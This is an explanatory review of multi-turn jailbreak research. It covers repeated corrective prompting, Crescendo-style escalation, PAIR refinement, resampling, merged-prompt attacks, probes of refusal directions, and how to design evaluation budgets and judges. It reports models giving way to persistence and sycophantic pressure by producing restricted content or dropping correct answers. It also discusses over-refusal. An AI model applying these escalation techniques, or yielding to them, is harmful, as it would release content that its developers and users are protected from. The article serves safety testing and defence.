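# Repeated corrective prompting: how feedback over many attempts steers language models toward restricted content, and how to test and defend against it

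## What repeated corrective prompting is, and how it differs from a single refusal test

Repeated corrective prompting means asking a language model for the same thing several times, each time telling it what was wrong with its last reply. Most of this is ordinary use, such as asking for a shorter version of a cover letter. It becomes a safety question when a user asks for content the developers do not want the model to produce, gets a refusal or a partial answer, and keeps correcting the model until it complies.

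The usual way to test refusals is a single-shot refusal test, in which an evaluator sends each request on a list of restricted requests once, in a new conversation, and counts how many the model refuses. This test is easy to run and repeat, but persistent users don't stop after one attempt. Their fifth request, with a complaint attached, may get a different reply from the first because the model's input has changed.

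### How a chat model produces a reply

A language model continues text. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words: for each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one, appends it and starts again. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, write the probability of a whole reply as a product, which in slightly simpler notation is

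$$P(r \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} P(r_i \mid x, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1})$$

where $x$ is the entire input and $r_1, \dots, r_L$ are the tokens of the reply. The draw involves chance, so the same input can produce a refusal on Monday and an answer on Tuesday. A setting called temperature controls how much chance; at zero the program simply takes the most probable token. The formula also shows that every token depends on all the text before it, including the part of the reply that the model has already written.

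A chat is the same process with a longer input. The software joins the whole conversation into one sequence, with markers that separate the user's messages from the assistant's, as *Knowledge-Driven Multi-Turn Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2026) describes. Anthropic's API keeps nothing between requests by default, and the developer's program sends the full conversation again each time, according to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*. A newer beta feature can store the conversation on the server. The model's parameters stay the same throughout the chat while the input grows.

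Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, put this in one line:

$$r_t = M(q_t \mid H_{t-1}), \qquad H_t = H_{t-1} \cup \{(q_t, r_t)\}$$

The target model, $M$, is the model under test. Each turn $t$ consists of a user message $q_t$ and the model's reply $r_t$. The conversation history $H_{t-1}$ contains all earlier messages and replies. $H_0$, the history before the first turn, holds any standing instructions from the developer, as in *SoK*, a survey of multi-turn attacks by Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026). By the fifth turn, the input contains four earlier requests or complaints from the user and four earlier replies from the model, and those replies can matter as much as what the user wrote.

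### Refusals and jailbreaks

Training on text alone does not make a model refuse reliably, so developers add refusals through further training. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's traditional method, which taught the model either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on the user's apparent intent. Yuan and colleagues call the result brittle because the training focuses much more on when to refuse than on which outputs are unsafe. In their example, OpenAI's o3 model fully answered a technical question but refused a differently worded request for exactly the same information.

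With GPT-5, OpenAI moved to what it calls safe-completion training, which grades the model's output. One automatic grader scores a reply's safety, $s$, and another scores its helpfulness, $h$, both between 0 and 1. The reward is the product $h \cdot s$, so an unsafe reply gets no reward however helpful it is, while a polite refusal with a useful alternative gets some. OpenAI still describes GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 model, in terms of completing unsafe requests safely and avoiding needless refusals.

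The change makes refusals harder to count. A model trained this way often gives a partial answer, with generalities where the user wanted specifics, which is neither a refusal nor a failure. A partial answer also gives a persistent user more to correct than a flat refusal does, because the user can naturally object that it is too vague. Tests would need to measure whether this makes persistence more effective.

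A jailbreak is an input, or series of inputs, that gets a model to produce content its developers trained or instructed it to withhold. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) say in *Great, Now Write an Article About That* that such attacks aim to narrow the gap between what a model can do and what it is willing to do. Elicitation is the broader term for any effort to draw out an output or ability that a model does not show when simply asked. The opposite error to a jailbreak is over-refusal, where a model refuses harmless requests. A developer can nearly always reduce one of these errors by accepting more of the other.

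Trained refusals are only one layer of protection in a commercial product. OpenAI also lists after-the-fact detection and separate classifiers that screen for abuse. An evaluator who tests a finished product therefore tests all the active layers together, and a blocked reply may not come from the model itself.

### Four kinds of test

Repeated attempts differ in whether the user learns from earlier replies and whether the model receives them. Resampling means trying again without using anything learned from earlier replies. Refinement means changing the next message based on the previous reply, either within a single conversation or across a series of new ones.

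| Test | What the user sends | What the model receives | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | $q$, once | $H_0$ and $q$ | The usual response to a plain request | Rare failures, or any effect of persistence |
| Resampling | The same $q$, up to $N$ times, each in a new conversation | $H_0$ and $q$ | Failures that chance alone will produce | Whether feedback helps the user |
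| Refinement across new conversations | $q_t$, rewritten after reading earlier replies | $H_0$ and $q_t$ | Whether a user who learns from replies can find a wording that works | Whether earlier turns change the model's replies |
| Refinement inside one conversation | $q_t$, written after reading earlier replies | $H_{t-1}$ and $q_t$ | Whether a persistent exchange ends in restricted content | Whether the new wording, the history or the extra tries made the difference |

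To see the differences in a harmless case, suppose a publisher's reading app has a built-in assistant whose standing instructions forbid revealing how a certain novel ends. A reader wants the ending and finds every answer too vague.

In a single refusal test, the reader asks how the book ends, the assistant declines, adding only that the last chapter is bittersweet, and the evaluator records a refusal. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models under 20 sampling settings each (four temperatures, five random seeds). Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests changed verdict at least once among refusal, partial answer and compliance. Some of those changes came from the automatic judge rather than the models. Even so, for one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, a single attempt matched the verdict from many samples 92.5% of the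 time. One attempt is therefore a fair guide to what such a model usually does, but a poor guide to what it will do if someone keeps asking. A single attempt is least reliable where the rule itself is unclear. In an exploratory breakdown, 89% of the copyright-related requests were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm.

**Resampling.** Now the reader opens twenty new chats and pastes the same question into each. The model declines nineteen times and once, by chance, names the character who dies. The reader has learned nothing from the earlier attempts and has never been able to say "too vague", because no chat contains an earlier answer to criticize.

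Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran this test on Llama 2-7B, a small model from 2023, with 50 harmful requests. The model complied with none of them when asked once. When asked each one 100 times in the same words, it complied at least once with half of them, according to a language model that graded the replies. That figure may be too high, because the grader had 100 chances per request to wrongly mark a reply as compliant. A cruder method, which counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as compliance, gave 100%, but some of the replies were incoherent or off topic.

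**Refinement across new conversations.** The reader finds the answer "bittersweet" too vague and opens a new chat. The assistant can't see the earlier exchange there, so the reader can't just complain about the answer and has to write a complete new question that asks for the missing detail. If the reply to this more pointed question also disappoints, the reader uses what they remember of the earlier attempts to rewrite it again.

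Success in this test shows that some wording works on a model with no earlier turns to influence it. It does not by itself show that the feedback helped, because each refinement is also another try, and more tries alone can produce a success. In experiments by Nguyen and colleagues on Llama 2, PAIR, an automated form of this test, succeeded on 8% of requests with up to nine replies per request, while plain repetition reached 50% with 100 replies, according to the same kind of judge. Repetition had about eleven times as many replies, so these rates do not show that it is the stronger method, and success rates are hard to interpret without the number of tries.

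In this form, each exchange is one message long, so a conversation-level safeguard, which examines the whole exchange and not only the latest message, has nothing more to examine. Li and colleagues distinguish monitoring of a turn, of a session, and across sessions, and only the last can connect the reader's separate chats. The service may still recognise a user who starts a new conversation. OpenAI reports that for its Astra model it improved how its safeguards handle context across conversations. An evaluator who wants truly separate attempts has to check whether the product links them or carries memories from one chat to the next.

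**Refinement inside one conversation.** The reader stays in the first chat and types "too vague". This short complaint is enough because the input also includes the original question and the hint about a bittersweet chapter. The next reply says that the sadness has to do with a departure. The reader complains again, and the model says which of the sisters departs. Two turns later the reader knows the ending, although perhaps no single reply contained it. The evaluator must decide whether to grade the last reply or the whole exchange. The framework of Zhang and colleagues allows either, and here the choice can change a pass to a fail.

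Repeated corrective prompting is the test closest to what a persistent person does, and it finds failures that single prompts miss. *MultiBreak* (2026) compared multi-turn conversations with single adversarial prompts that had the same harmful aims, allowing one attempt at each. The conversations exposed more failures, using messages that looked harmless on their own. Developers also cannot safely infer one result from the other. Anthropic reports the two separately for Claude Mythos 5.1, which gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models but did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn testing.

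The weakness of a repeated corrective prompting test is that several things change at once. By turn five, the person prompting has had five tries, refined the request and filled the history with hints, and any of these could explain why the attack worked. *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* (2026) examines the role of the history by removing earlier messages from an attack and keeping the later ones unchanged, to measure how much of that history the attack still needed. A simpler check is to send the final question in a new chat. If it works there too, the earlier turns may have helped the person find the question, but the model did not need to see them.

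Neither form of refinement can run from a fixed list of prompts, because each message depends on the reply before it. Russinovich and colleagues cite this as one reason good multi-turn test sets are hard to build. Automated tests therefore use a simulated user, a language model that plays the persistent person, and a judge, the person or model that decides whether a reply counts as restricted content. Results are usually reported as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of restricted requests for which the judge finds that the model complied. ASR@N is the success rate when each request may have up to N tries. A test's budget is its combined limits on turns, retries, restarts and queries.

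### The same loop improves a draft

Nothing in the reader's method is peculiar to jailbreaks. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, published the same loop as a way to get better work out of a model. The model writes a draft, $y_0$. The same model then receives a prompt to criticise the draft, which gives feedback $fb_0$, and a further prompt to revise in the light of it. Each revision works from the whole record so far:

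$$y_{t+1} = M(p \,\|\, x \,\|\, y_0 \,\|\, fb_0 \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, y_t \,\|\, fb_t)$$

Here $x$ is the task, $p$ is the instruction to revise, and the double bars mean that the program joins the pieces end to end. If a person's comments replace the model's own criticism, this becomes the conversation formula, with drafts as the replies and feedback as the messages. The program keeps the earlier rounds in the input so that the model can avoid repeating its mistakes.

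Revising with feedback improved the output on most tasks. When the model had to write a sentence using up to 30 given concepts, the average score rose from 29.0 for the first draft to 40.3, 46.7 and then 49.7 over three revisions, with a smaller gain each time. Specific feedback worked better than generic feedback. On a task that reversed the sentiment of a text, specific feedback scored 43.2, generic feedback 31.2, and revision without feedback 0. The differences were much smaller for making code faster, where the scores were 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8. "Too vague" is generic feedback, and even generic feedback beat none in all three tasks where they were compared.

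Mathematics was the exception. Scores hardly changed because the model seldom detected its wrong answers, but they rose by more than five points when an outside source identified the errors. A person who knows what the answer should look like can provide the same information. These results show that using feedback, including the record of earlier feedback, is part of what makes a chat model useful. They come from 2023 models on permitted tasks, so they do not show that feedback gradually overcomes a refusal. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) lists Self-Refine among the standard ways to improve answers by using more computation.

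This is why a developer cannot simply ban the loop. A rule against correcting the assistant after an unsatisfactory answer would also stop the reader of the novel and everyone who wants a shorter cover letter. People seeking restricted content word their complaints the same way, so a safeguard has to examine the content that the corrections are leading towards if it is to block misuse without over-refusing.

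### Where the methods came from

People first did this by hand. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its faults. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) recruited 324 crowdworkers to hold open-ended conversations with Anthropic's models and try to make them behave badly. The workers produced 38,961 attacks, mostly one to four turns long. After each message they saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one, so the set-up already combined refinement with a little resampling. The results were also an early sign that static tests could mislead. Prompting a model to be helpful, honest and harmless had looked effective as a safety measure in the group's earlier static evaluations, but the prompted models were not significantly harder for live attackers to break than plain ones.

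In 2023, Chao and colleagues automated the process with PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement). An attacker model writes a prompt, the target model answers, and a judge model scores the answer. If the attempt fails, the prompt, answer and score go back to the attacker for another try. The attacker keeps the full history, while the target answers each prompt without any history, which makes PAIR the standard example of refinement across new conversations. Chao and colleagues usually ran 30 separate streams of only three rounds each, which allowed at most two corrections per stream.

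Crescendo, which Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft presented in 2024, works through the conversation itself. The attacker opens with a harmless general question, then asks for a little more at each turn, referring back to the model's own replies. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (2025) notes that models with little or no conversation history resist Crescendo better because it relies on those earlier replies. In Li and colleagues' terms, this is dialogue escalation, in which the requests themselves escalate. They contrast it with strategy refinement, in which the target stays fixed and the approach changes. The reader of the novel, who wants the ending from the first message on, is closer to strategy refinement, though one attack can do both.

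Crescendo is also hard to place in either of the last two rows of the table. When a model refused, the researchers usually edited the question and sent it again, or started a new chat if the interface did not allow editing. Both methods removed the refusal from the conversation history, so only the user could draw on it in later attempts. An evaluator who reports only that a test was "multi-turn" leaves out whether the model could see its earlier refusals, which may well affect how it behaves.

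Later methods elaborated on the same loop. *THRD* (2026) lists several, including Tempest, which explores many branches of a conversation at once, and X-Teaming, which divides planning and checking among several cooperating models. Researchers still use Crescendo, which was one of five attacks Zhang and colleagues compared in 2026. When they combined parts of it with parts of X-Teaming, the hybrid outperformed both original methods on 19 of 21 target models.

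## How earlier turns change what a model will produce

Only the input changes during a chat, so if a model refuses a request on turn one and grants it on turn five, the cause is either chance or something in the longer input.

When the reader first asks how the novel ends, the input contains the rule against telling and a plain request to break it, and the most probable reply opens with a refusal. That opening largely determines the rest of the reply, because every later token depends on it. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) cites research by Qi and colleagues in which safety behaviour is concentrated mostly in a reply's first few tokens.

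By turn five, the latest message may be only "which sister?", which mentions neither the rule nor the ending. The assistant's own replies already discuss the last chapter, and a text that discusses a topic is most likely to continue discussing it. The user has also complained several times, and developers train chat models partly on ratings from people, who tend to like agreeable answers. All of this could make the model more likely to answer. An earlier refusal should make it less likely to answer, since another refusal would be a natural continuation.

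That account is plausible, and researchers have tested it by measuring the model's internal state as the conversation grows and by editing the history to see whether the reply changes.

### Reading harmfulness from inside the model

A model represents each token of text as a list of numbers, called a hidden state, which every layer of the network revises. In Llama-3-8B, a small open model from 2024, the list has 4,096 numbers. Researchers can train a small separate classifier, called a probe, to detect some property of the text from its hidden states.

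In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) trained probes to tell harmful replies from benign ones. They used 2,400 examples of each kind, each a single request and its reply. The probes classified more than 99% of tokens correctly on held-out single-turn examples.

The researchers then took conversations in which Crescendo, the gradually escalating attack, had succeeded. They kept the final harmful reply $r_n$ exactly as it was and varied how much of the conversation came before it. With the last $k$ turns included, the model reads

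$$x_k = (q_{n-k+1}, r_{n-k+1}, \dots, q_n, r_n)$$

and the measure is the share of tokens in $r_n$ that the probe labels harmful. The words under test are the same for every $k$, so only the context can change the reading.

The share tended to fall as $k$ rose, usually dropping sharply between one turn and two. When the researchers replaced the history with a direct statement of what the attacker wanted, the share rose again. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that because no single message states the harm, the model's state stays in the region it occupies for harmless text. By the last turn, the history contains everything needed for the restricted answer, but the model still represents that answer as benign.

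Circuit breakers are a defence that retrains a model so that its hidden states for harmful text diverge from their usual pattern and interrupt the output. In the same tests, automated Crescendo attacks succeeded 54.2% of the time on a version of Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers, compared with 64.2% on the original model. The defence's developers had reported an average success rate of 3.8% for single-turn attacks.

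The defence clearly protects much less against Crescendo than the single-turn figure suggests. But the gap between 3.8% and 54.2% does not measure the effect of turns alone, because the two numbers come from separate papers with different attacks, and the Crescendo attacker could use up to ten turns and withdraw up to ten messages. The automated judge also sometimes disagreed with the researchers' definition of success, so they manually carried out the five attacks they studied in depth.

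The evidence comes from only five conversations, one attack and two versions of one small model. The probes were also trained only on single exchanges, so they may react to the length of the input as well as to harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how far the probes capture the way the model itself represents harmfulness. Testing the same harmful reply after an equally long harmless conversation would help separate the effects of length and harm.

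In a small test, *ALTSTEER* (2026) placed one harmless, related question and answer before a plainly harmful request. The signal it uses to recognise requests that call for refusal fell only from 93.0% to 89.5%. A little innocent context seems to have little effect when the request is openly harmful, which fits the idea that Crescendo depends on never stating the harm outright.

### The refusal direction

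A reading of harmfulness does not show whether the model is about to refuse. *Question, Then Affirm* (2026) cites evidence that models can encode harmfulness and refusal separately. For refusal, the usual measure is the refusal direction, which Arditi and colleagues described in 2024. Researchers average the hidden states for a set of harmful requests, do the same for harmless ones, and subtract:

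$$d = \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad p(x) = \frac{h(x) \cdot d}{\lVert d \rVert}$$

The projection $p(x)$ is how far the hidden state for an input $x$ points along $d$. Arditi and colleagues found that suppressing this component stopped models from refusing, so it helps cause refusals. *Question, Then Affirm* reports a small causal test on 13 cases, selected because one form of a prompt drew a refusal and two other forms did not. Restoring an internal difference between the forms brought the refusal back in 12 of them.

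*State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tracked the projection through multi-turn attacks on Llama-3-8B. In the final layer, the projection was 2.35 for a plain restricted request. In the attack conversation, it was 0.13 after the first turn, 0.08 after the second and −0.008 after the third.

About 94% of that decline came at the first turn, when there was hardly any history, so how the conversation opened must account for most of it and accumulated turns for only the rest.

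The measure is also a poor predictor of whether an attack succeeds. Li, Zhang and colleagues found that two existing attacks, X-Teaming and ActorAttack, left the projection clearly positive. But on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, they succeeded against the same model 85.5% and 79% of the time respectively, not far below the new method's 89%. A model can evidently produce restricted content while its hidden state still points towards refusal.

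Ordinary technical discussions and creative writing also have low projections, so a low projection is not a sign of an attack either. The direction is also not specific to harm. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports that refusing a dangerous request and declining to answer for lack of knowledge share one dominant direction.

### Editing the history

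To find out whether the conversation history causes compliance, researchers have to change that history. Li, Zhang and colleagues began by removing it, so that Llama-3-8B received each message as if it were the first. The share of requests that ended in a full violation fell by 25.5 percentage points, more than when they removed any other part of the method.

The complete method had reached 94% on the same model and requests. Roughly 70% of the requests therefore still ended in a violation without any history. History made a large difference, but most of the successes came from the wording of the messages and repeated tries.

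With the final question kept the same, shuffling the earlier material lowered compliance even though its content was unchanged. Cutting the material short also lowered compliance, as did inserting a refusal at the beginning, middle or end. The refusal had the strongest effect when it came late or replaced the opening. Oddly, keeping only the last part of the history worked better for the attacker than keeping the last two.

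Li, Zhang and colleagues offer a way to think about these results, without claiming that models literally work this way. Safety training gives the model a starting belief that it should refuse, and each turn is evidence for or against. In the simplest version of this idea,

$$\log\frac{P(C \mid H_t)}{P(R \mid H_t)} = \log\frac{P(C)}{P(R)} + \sum_{i=1}^{t} \log\frac{P(e_i \mid C)}{P(e_i \mid R)}$$

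where $C$ is an exchange in which the assistant complies, $R$ is one in which it refuses, and $e_i$ is the content of turn $i$. A compliant reply adds a positive term and a refusal a negative one. But a sum comes out the same in any order, so the shuffling result rules out this simplest version. What a turn does must depend on the turns before it.

Another possible explanation for the shuffling result is that a scrambled conversation is hard to follow, so a model may do worse at any task after reading one. Repeating the shuffle with harmless requests would show how much of the drop is related to safety.

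Refusals that a model produces on its own are harder to interpret than inserted ones. Jordan cites an analysis by Singhania and colleagues of multilingual red-teaming conversations, in which attack success fell from 54.7% to 6.6% when the first reply was a refusal. The early refusal may have made the model more resistant to later attempts, or the model may have been refusing requests it would have kept refusing anyway.

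*Useless but Safe?* (2026) found that when users went on to clarify what they wanted, conversations ended with similar harmfulness scores regardless of how safe the first reply was. However, a regression in the same paper linked safer first replies to safer conversations. An early refusal is probably a good sign, but it isn't enough to count the whole conversation as a pass.

### Gradual erosion or an early shift

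Most of these conversations lasted fewer than ten turns. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, ran much longer ones on three open models. The simulated user was a second copy of the model under test, instructed to keep pursuing one harmful aim. Llama Guard 4, an automated classifier, labelled every reply safe or unsafe.

Salmani and Lewis measure depth in messages, counting the opening request as depth 0, so depth 11 is the model's sixth reply and depth 101 is its 51st. Up to depth 11, they followed every branch of a tree in which each side wrote two alternatives at each step. Each tree had 2,048 paths, and they repeated this with ten random seeds. For the longer test, they sampled 2,500 conversations per model and request. The table gives the share of replies that the classifier labelled safe.

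| Model | Request | First reply (depth 1) | Sixth reply (depth 11) | 51st reply (depth 101) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical advice | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapon construction | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical advice | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapon construction | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical advice | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapon construction | 100% | 52% | 36% |

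The share of safe replies fell from 85–100% at the first reply to 38–61% at the sixth (depth 11) and 15–44% at the 51st (depth 101). Averaged over the six rows, it dropped 47 points between the first reply and the sixth, but only 19 more over the next 45 replies.

These percentages are the shares of replies that were unsafe at a given depth. The conversations continued after the first unsafe reply, so a conversation with an early unsafe reply could add another at every later depth. The share of conversations with at least one unsafe reply must be at least as high as the unsafe share at any single depth, so for Gemma and the medical request it was at least 85%.

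In the later part of the conversations, the classifier rated the simulated user's messages as safer, while the model's replies grew less safe. More aggressive wording is therefore unlikely to explain the decline. But Salmani and Lewis point out that a message such as "which sister?" can look innocent and still further the harmful aim.

The test does not establish that conversation length alone caused the change, because the number of turns, the user's messages and the model's own concessions all grew together. It also covered only two requests and three fairly small models, and a single automated judge labelled the replies. The results show that this kind of decline can happen, but not how common it is.

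Li, Zhang and colleagues argue that safety fails through an abrupt early shift and that gradual erosion is unnecessary. Their projections support this, since nearly all of the change occurs at the first turn. The long conversations fit either explanation. Their average keeps falling for a hundred messages, which could happen if each conversation eroded gradually or if thousands of conversations each flipped suddenly at a different point. Settling the question would require measuring when the first unsafe reply occurs in each conversation, as Salmani and Lewis recommend.

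Bullwinkel and colleagues counted turns backwards from the end of the conversation, so going from one turn to two adds the exchange just before the final question. The sharp drop in the probe readings therefore shows that recent context matters a great deal, but it is little evidence of when the change took place, including whether it happened early.

*SafeMT* (2025), which tested models that handle images as well as text, found that attacks succeeded less often when the harmful intent appeared early in the dialogue. Its researchers suggest that models follow their safety training less reliably as a conversation goes on. Another possible explanation is that an early harmful request draws an early refusal, which stays in the history and makes further refusals more likely. Li, Zhang and colleagues' results with inserted refusals make this explanation at least as credible.

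### Turn-taking or merely the text

The markers that separate the user's messages from the assistant's might themselves affect what a model produces, if the model continues its earlier concessions because it treats them as its own.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this by pasting the entire history, including the model's replies, into one user message, so the model no longer appeared to have written those replies. The probe readings were nearly identical to those for the real conversation, and the model still produced the restricted content in four of the five cases.

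When the researchers blocked the earlier replies from influencing the final one, the harmful readings rose in some conversations, so the content of those replies mattered there. In others the readings barely changed, presumably because the user's messages had most of the influence. Blocking the replies was not a practical shortcut for an attacker, who first had to hold the conversation to obtain them.

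Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *One-Shot is Enough*, went further and left out the model's replies. Their method, M2S (multi-turn to single-turn), merges the user's messages from a conversation into a single prompt. They applied it in three formats to 537 successful jailbreak conversations produced by professional red-teamers. A judge scored each reply to the merged prompts from 0 to 1 for harmfulness, and a score of 0.25 or higher counted as a success.

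| Model | Original conversations | Merged prompts, lowest to highest of three formats | Best of the three for each conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 68.2–85.8% | 89.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 67.0% | 59.2–63.1% | 70.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 80.1% | 86.8–88.8% | 95.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.5% | 83.2–88.6% | 95.5% |

The best-known claim from this work, an improvement of up to 17.5 points over the original conversations, comes from the last column, where the merged prompts had three tries and the conversation had one. With one format at a time, the difference ranged from a loss of 7.8 points to a gain of 14.3, with six gains and six losses across the twelve comparisons.

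The result also depends on which harmfulness scores count as success. If only the maximum score counts, the merged prompts did worse than the conversations in ten of the twelve comparisons. For GPT-4o mini, the share of replies with that score fell from 31.7% with the conversations to between 15.6% and 22.9% with the merged prompts. Merging the messages kept most of the successes but often produced less complete answers, so the conversations seem to have added detail.

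Ha and colleagues started from conversations that had already worked. Their figures show that the text of a successful attack keeps much of its effectiveness when the turns are merged into one prompt, but they don't measure how often someone could write that text without first having the conversation. The M2S results are compatible with the ablation by Li, Zhang and colleagues, in which removing the history lowered attack success by 25.5 points, because merging keeps the user's part of the text that the ablation removes.

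Splitting material across turns has no consistent effect outside jailbreaking either. *DailySafe* (2026) tested whether models notice everyday dangers across several messages and images, then repeated the test with all the user's material in one request. Averaged over 16 models, its two main scores changed by only 1.2 and 2.1 points. Individual models changed much more, from a loss of 9.4 points on one of the scores to a gain of 6.5.

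A conversation that ends in restricted content might therefore have worked just as well if it had been sent as a single message. A filter that reads only the latest message might catch that single message but would miss the conversation.

### Earlier concessions and earlier refusals

People who have agreed to a small request are more likely to agree to a larger one, which psychologists call the foot-in-the-door effect. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) tested this and several other principles of persuasion on Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. In 126,000 conversations, they asked the models for instructions to make regulated substances. They chose substances for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied, so that compliance could rise or fall.

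The models complied 47% of the time when they received the request directly and 83% of the time when they had first answered an easier, related request. Across all the principles, average compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3%. This increase was smaller than in the group's preliminary study, *Call Me A Jerk* (2025), which included a milder kind of request and in which compliance by the older GPT-4o mini rose from about 33% to 72%. Meincke and colleagues warn against treating the results as a ranking of principles, because the size of each effect depended on how they worded the principle.

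The rise from 47% to 83% shows that an earlier concession can have a large effect, but not why it does. The direct request had no earlier turn, so several things changed at once: the model had already complied once, its context held relevant chemistry, and the conversation was past its first exchange.

Jordan's experiment makes the last of these an unlikely cause. Jordan gave nine commercial models, including the same three, 60 requests for a critical opinion about some kind of institution. All nine were less willing to give the opinion, by 17.8 points overall, when first asked a harmless factual question on the same topic. An earlier exchange therefore does not automatically make a model more willing to comply. The effect that Meincke and colleagues found presumably comes from the earlier answer's content or from its being a concession, although requests for opinions are very different from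 requests for chemistry instructions.

Jordan's experiment mainly tested the opposite sequence, in which the model refuses a large request and the user then makes a smaller one. This also tends to raise compliance among people. Claude Opus 5 gave the opinion sought in the smaller request 29.3% of the time when asked directly and 65.8% of the time after refusing the larger request. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rate fell from 24.7% to 1.7%.

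An earlier refusal of an unrelated request also had opposite effects on different models. It raised later compliance by 16.8 points on Opus 5 and 10.7 on Opus 4.5, but lowered it by 11.8 to 30.5 points on five other models. The finding that refusals in the history lead to more refusals therefore doesn't hold for all models.

No model, however, became significantly more compliant with the requests that the models refused on public benchmarks, and Opus 5 became 13.3 points less compliant. Most of these requests asked for something usable, such as instructions or code. Jordan suggests that a model tends to stay consistent with the refusal it has just given, which may cover a smaller piece of the same instructions but not a mild opinion. That would explain the pattern, but Jordan inferred it from behaviour alone.

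### Yielding to pressure

Repeated correction also puts social pressure on the model, even when it adds no new information. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to give in to a user's views or wishes. Researchers usually study it with facts and opinions, where giving in means dropping a correct answer.

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) tested three small open models on multiple-choice questions. A wrong opinion that the user repeated over several rounds changed more answers than one the user gave only once. Pushback that merely challenged the answer changed only 10.7% of answers on Mistral-7B and 0.8% on Gemma-2-9B. On Llama-3.1-8B it changed 38.6%, slightly more than a single wrong opinion did. Saying which answer the user wants usually works better than just objecting, much as specific feedback worked better than generic feedback when models revised their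 drafts.

A model that changes its answer under pressure may be correcting a mistake. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that when replies were too short for models to finish reasoning, correcting a wrong answer and giving up a right one looked like a single tendency to change the answer. When models had enough space, the two behaviors became distinguishable, and pushback led to more corrections than abandoned right answers. The same could apply to refusals, because a model should change its reply when a user objects to an over-refusal. A test that counts every reversal as a success for the attacker would wrongly include these corrections.

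Most tests of sycophancy are short, but *SPINE* (2026) extends to 25 turns and adapts each challenge to the model's last reply. The broadest comparison of models is *Conduct Under Pressure* (Parikh, 2026), which sent 60 models the same four messages of mounting pressure in each of nine situations. In some, the user insisted on a false statement or wanted encouragement for a bad plan. In others, the user asked for a document the model should not write, such as a doctor's note for a sick day the user had not taken.

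Newer and more capable models gave way less often. The correlation between a model's score on a capability index and its rate of giving way was −0.64 in the first set of situations and −0.69 in the second. Parikh could not separate the effect of capability from that of release date, because the two rose almost together. Given this trend, exact figures from Llama-3-8B, which much of the research into hidden states and edited histories relies on, may not apply to newer, more capable models.

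The timing of the failures depended on what the user wanted. With the bad plans, models nearly always warned the user at first and gave way on the third or fourth turn, often by apologising for the warning without endorsing the plan. With the doctor's note, 94% of failures came in the first reply, as did 79% with a request for fake customer reviews. A single-shot refusal test would have caught most of the failures on these last two requests.

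## Setting up a test: the user, the budget and the measure of success

How often a model produces restricted content in a test conversation depends partly on who or what plays the user, when the conversation ends, and how a judge classifies the replies, many of which are neither refusals nor full answers. One published attack on GPT-4o succeeded on 86.8% of requests according to the attack's own judge, but on 17.6% when three judges had to agree.

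Those figures come from MT-JailBench, a benchmark Zhang and colleagues published in May 2026. They rebuilt five multi-turn attacks inside one program so they could keep the budget and judge constant and swap individual parts between attacks.

### The parts of a test

The program divides every attack into five parts, and the same division works for almost any test of persistence.

| Part | What it does | In the reading-app test |
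|---|---|---|
| Strategy | Sets the general plan for the conversation | Ask for the ending and object to vague answers |
| Prompt generation | Writes the messages, either all in advance or one at a time after each reply | The simulated reader writes a new question after each reply |
| Refinement | Rewrites a message that failed, keeping its purpose | Reword a question that the assistant declined |
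| Flow control | Chooses whether to continue, retry, go back, restart or stop | Allow three retries per question and stop once the ending is out |
| Evaluation | Compares the result with the original request | Check whether the reader now knows the ending |

In symbols, one turn runs like this:

$$q_t \sim G(\pi, x, H_{t-1}, e_{<t}), \quad r_t = M(q_t \mid H_{t-1}), \quad e_t = E(r_t, x), \quad a_t = C(H_t, e_t)$$

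The generator $G$ writes a message using the strategy $\pi$, the restricted behaviour $x$, the conversation history and the earlier verdicts. The target model $M$ replies, the evaluator $E$ compares the reply with $x$, and the controller $C$ picks the next action $a_t$. If that action is a retry, the refinement step rewrites $q_t$ and the program sends the new version. In a human test, the tester does the first four jobs and a reviewer usually does the fifth.

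To find out which parts matter, Zhang and colleagues started from Crescendo and replaced one part at a time with its counterpart from another attack. Prompt generation made the most difference. Refinement and flow control added moderate gains.

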